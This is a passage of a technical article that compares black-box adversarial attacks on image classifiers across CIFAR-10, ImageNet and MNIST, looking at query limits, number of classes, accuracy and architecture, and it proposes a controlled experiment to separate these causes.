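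The query limit can therefore determine which dataset looks easier to attack. With a limit of a million queries, the plain version succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images. It needed a median of 97,493 queries, so with the CIFAR-10 limit of 100,000 it would have succeeded on only about half of them, compared with 96.5% on CIFAR-10. Mosli and colleagues found the same effect when they reran GenAttack with its recommended settings. They cut the limit to 30,000 queries, which they considered more realistic, and the success rate was 74.7% instead of 100%.

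ZOO used ten times as many queries on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but its untargeted success rate was lower and its queries per value fell from about 42 to 5. AdversarialPSO's queries per value fell from 0.4 to 0.01. Its swarm grew only from 10 particles to 20, although Mosli and colleagues themselves say that larger images need larger swarms.

QuEry Attack largely avoids this problem because its squares grow with the image, so the search doesn't have to make 49 times as many separate decisions on ImageNet. But the attack was also allowed twice as many queries on ImageNet. To match its ImageNet success rate on CIFAR-10, it would have to solve 17 of the 18 CIFAR-10 images it failed on, with another 42,000 queries for each. That seems unlikely because the median successful attack took 428 queries, but it would be easy to check.

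The number of possible positions matters for the one-pixel attack. Vargas and Su (*Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, 2019) took successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and moved the altered pixel to a random place in the same image. The attack still worked 3.1% of the time on a ResNet and 4.9% on LeNet, a much older and smaller design. On average, a colour that worked at one pixel would therefore work at about 32 of the image's 1,024 positions on the ResNet and about 50 on LeNet.

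Suppose a 227×227 image also has 32 to 50 such positions. Of differential evolution's 400 starting candidates, 12 to 20 would land on one in a CIFAR-10 image, compared with an average of fewer than 0.5 in the larger image. Su and colleagues used the same number of evaluations on both datasets because of time constraints, and expected more rounds or candidates to raise the success rate.

The pixel positions where the attack works also cluster. When Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel to one of its immediate neighbours, the attack still worked about a third of the time. This clustering guides differential evolution once the search gets close, but on a large image the search first has to find the cluster.

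More recent tests show the same pattern in queries. In Roith and colleagues' 2025 targeted attacks, the consensus swarm needed on average about 33 times as many queries on Inception-v3 as on CIFAR-10. Krone and colleagues' 2026 tests are less informative because Square Attack's success rates were close to 100% on both datasets, which left little room for a difference.

### Classes and clean accuracy

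An untargeted attack succeeds once any wrong class scores higher than the correct one. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the highest-scoring wrong class is often very close to the correct one. In the ImageNet photo of a tabby cat that Suzuki and colleagues attacked, the correct class scored only 0.7 higher in log-odds than the runner-up, "tiger cat", compared with a gap of about 5 or more for their CIFAR-10 image of a frog.

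These are single images, but the accuracies that Lapid and colleagues list suggest that other labels often score close to the correct one. Inception-v3 ranks the correct ImageNet label first for 78.8% of images and in its top five for 94.4%, so the correct label comes second to fifth for about one image in six.

Clean accuracy also fits the QuEry Attack results. At 6/255 on ImageNet, the less accurate a network was, the fewer queries the attack needed:

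| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Median queries, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Median queries, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78.8% | 276 | 93.7% | 428 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 211 | 93.6% | 565 |
| VGG-16 | 73.3% | 77 | 94.0% | 741 |

The CIFAR-10 networks are 15 to 21 percentage points more accurate than their ImageNet counterparts, and each took more queries to attack. A network that is right 94% of the time probably classifies its correctly labelled images with a larger margin than one that is right 75% of the time. In the tests by Mosli and colleagues, the two networks had almost the same accuracy, about 80% and 79%, so attacks on ImageNet had no such advantage. This may partly explain why the two groups found opposite trends.

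A comparison of three networks can't establish that accuracy is the cause, because the networks also differ in design. The one-pixel attack had a low success rate against AlexNet, even though AlexNet's accuracy was only 57%, so a less accurate network isn't always easier to fool.

Targeted attacks should be harder with more classes, because a random target is usually unlike the original. Su and colleagues found that one pixel could turn a cat into a dog much more easily than into an automobile, and most of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels for a tabby cat are less like a cat than a dog is. ZOO's results fit this pattern. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, its untargeted success rate fell by 11 points, while its targeted rate fell from 93.3% to 18% in the test by Alzantot and colleagues. GenAttack still reached all 100 of its ImageNet targets, so extra classes seem to slow a targeted search more than they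 block it.

### Architecture and the pictures themselves

An attack's success rate can vary more between networks trained on the same dataset than between datasets. Vargas and Su ran the one-pixel attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and counted a success only if the network had labelled the image correctly before the attack. The success rate was 59% on LeNet and 33% on the ResNet. This 26-point gap is nearly twice the 14-point gap that Su and colleagues found between the original CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet.

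Lapid and colleagues used the same three network designs on both datasets, which makes theirs the best of these comparisons. QuEry Attack did better on ImageNet with all three, but the gap at 6/255 was 8.5 points for Inception-v3, 4.5 for VGG-16 and only one for ResNet-50. For Inception-v3, the gap fell to 2.5 points at 12/255, and at 18/255 the attack succeeded on every image from both datasets. The networks still differ in more than their training images, because a design made for 299×299 pixels usually needs changes to work well at 32×32.

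Mosli and colleagues also tested AdversarialPSO on two more CIFAR-10 networks and got success rates of 97.8% and 100%. The success rate therefore varied little across the three networks, though all three were smaller than Inception-v3.

Results on MNIST's handwritten digits suggest that the content of the images matters too. MNIST images have only 784 values, about a quarter as many as CIFAR-10 images, yet they were harder to attack. AdversarialPSO succeeded on 96.3% of digits and 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images, although its starting bound was ten times as wide on the digits. QuEry Attack needed a bound of 60/255 to fool the network on 93.5% of digits, while 12/255 was enough for at least 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images. A likely reason is that the digits are nearly black and white, so a network can classify them accurately without responding to small changes in brightness. Image size alone can't explain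 such a large difference, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may differ in similar ways that are harder to see.

### A controlled comparison

Chitic's thesis comes close to varying resolution by itself. It attacks high-resolution photographs by building the perturbation on a reduced copy and enlarging it, with a success rate of 90%. But an ImageNet network normally shrinks such a photograph before classifying it, so the number of values that the network works with stays the same. To separate the causes, a tester would have to change one thing at a time:

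| Change | What stays the same | Cause it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge CIFAR-10 images sevenfold and average them back before the network | Network weights, pictures, labels, accuracy | Number of values |
| Add up an ImageNet network's 1,000 scores into ten broad groups | Network weights, pictures, number of values | Number and similarity of classes |
| Shrink ImageNet photographs to 32×32, enlarge them again, and train on these copies | Network design, labels, number of values | Fine detail |
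| Train on ImageNet photographs of CIFAR-10's classes at 32×32 | Network design, image size, number of classes | Choice of photographs |

The first two changes need no training, so running them on existing networks would take little compute. In the second, an attack would succeed only if it moved the image into the wrong group, for example from dogs to vehicles. The network mislabels some images among 1,000 classes but gets them right once the scores are grouped, so the tester should use only images that it labels correctly both ways.

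The third and fourth changes also alter the network's accuracy. To account for this, the tester could compare images with similar starting margins and train each network several times to see how much the results vary by chance. Every version should also have the same number of training photographs per class.

Each condition needs at least two searches, one that varies every value separately and one that uses a 32×32 grid on images of either size, so that the number of variables stays at 3,072. A gradient attack on the same images would show which failures come from the search. The tester should also report success at several L∞ bounds, at an L2 limit that grows with $\sqrt{n}$, and for attacks that change the same fraction of pixels, such as one pixel in the small image and 49 in the large one.

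It's better to run every attack to a high query limit and plot the success rate against the number of queries than to report success at a single limit. Readers can then compare the datasets at equal totals or at equal queries per variable. The tester needs about 430 images per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 95%. Most of the ImageNet tests in the first table used 200 or fewer.

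The first change also provides a check. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, a search over a 32×32 grid is identical to the original search over single pixels, so it should have the same success rate and use the same number of queries. If GenAttack's pattern holds, a search over all 150,528 values should need about 49 times as many queries.
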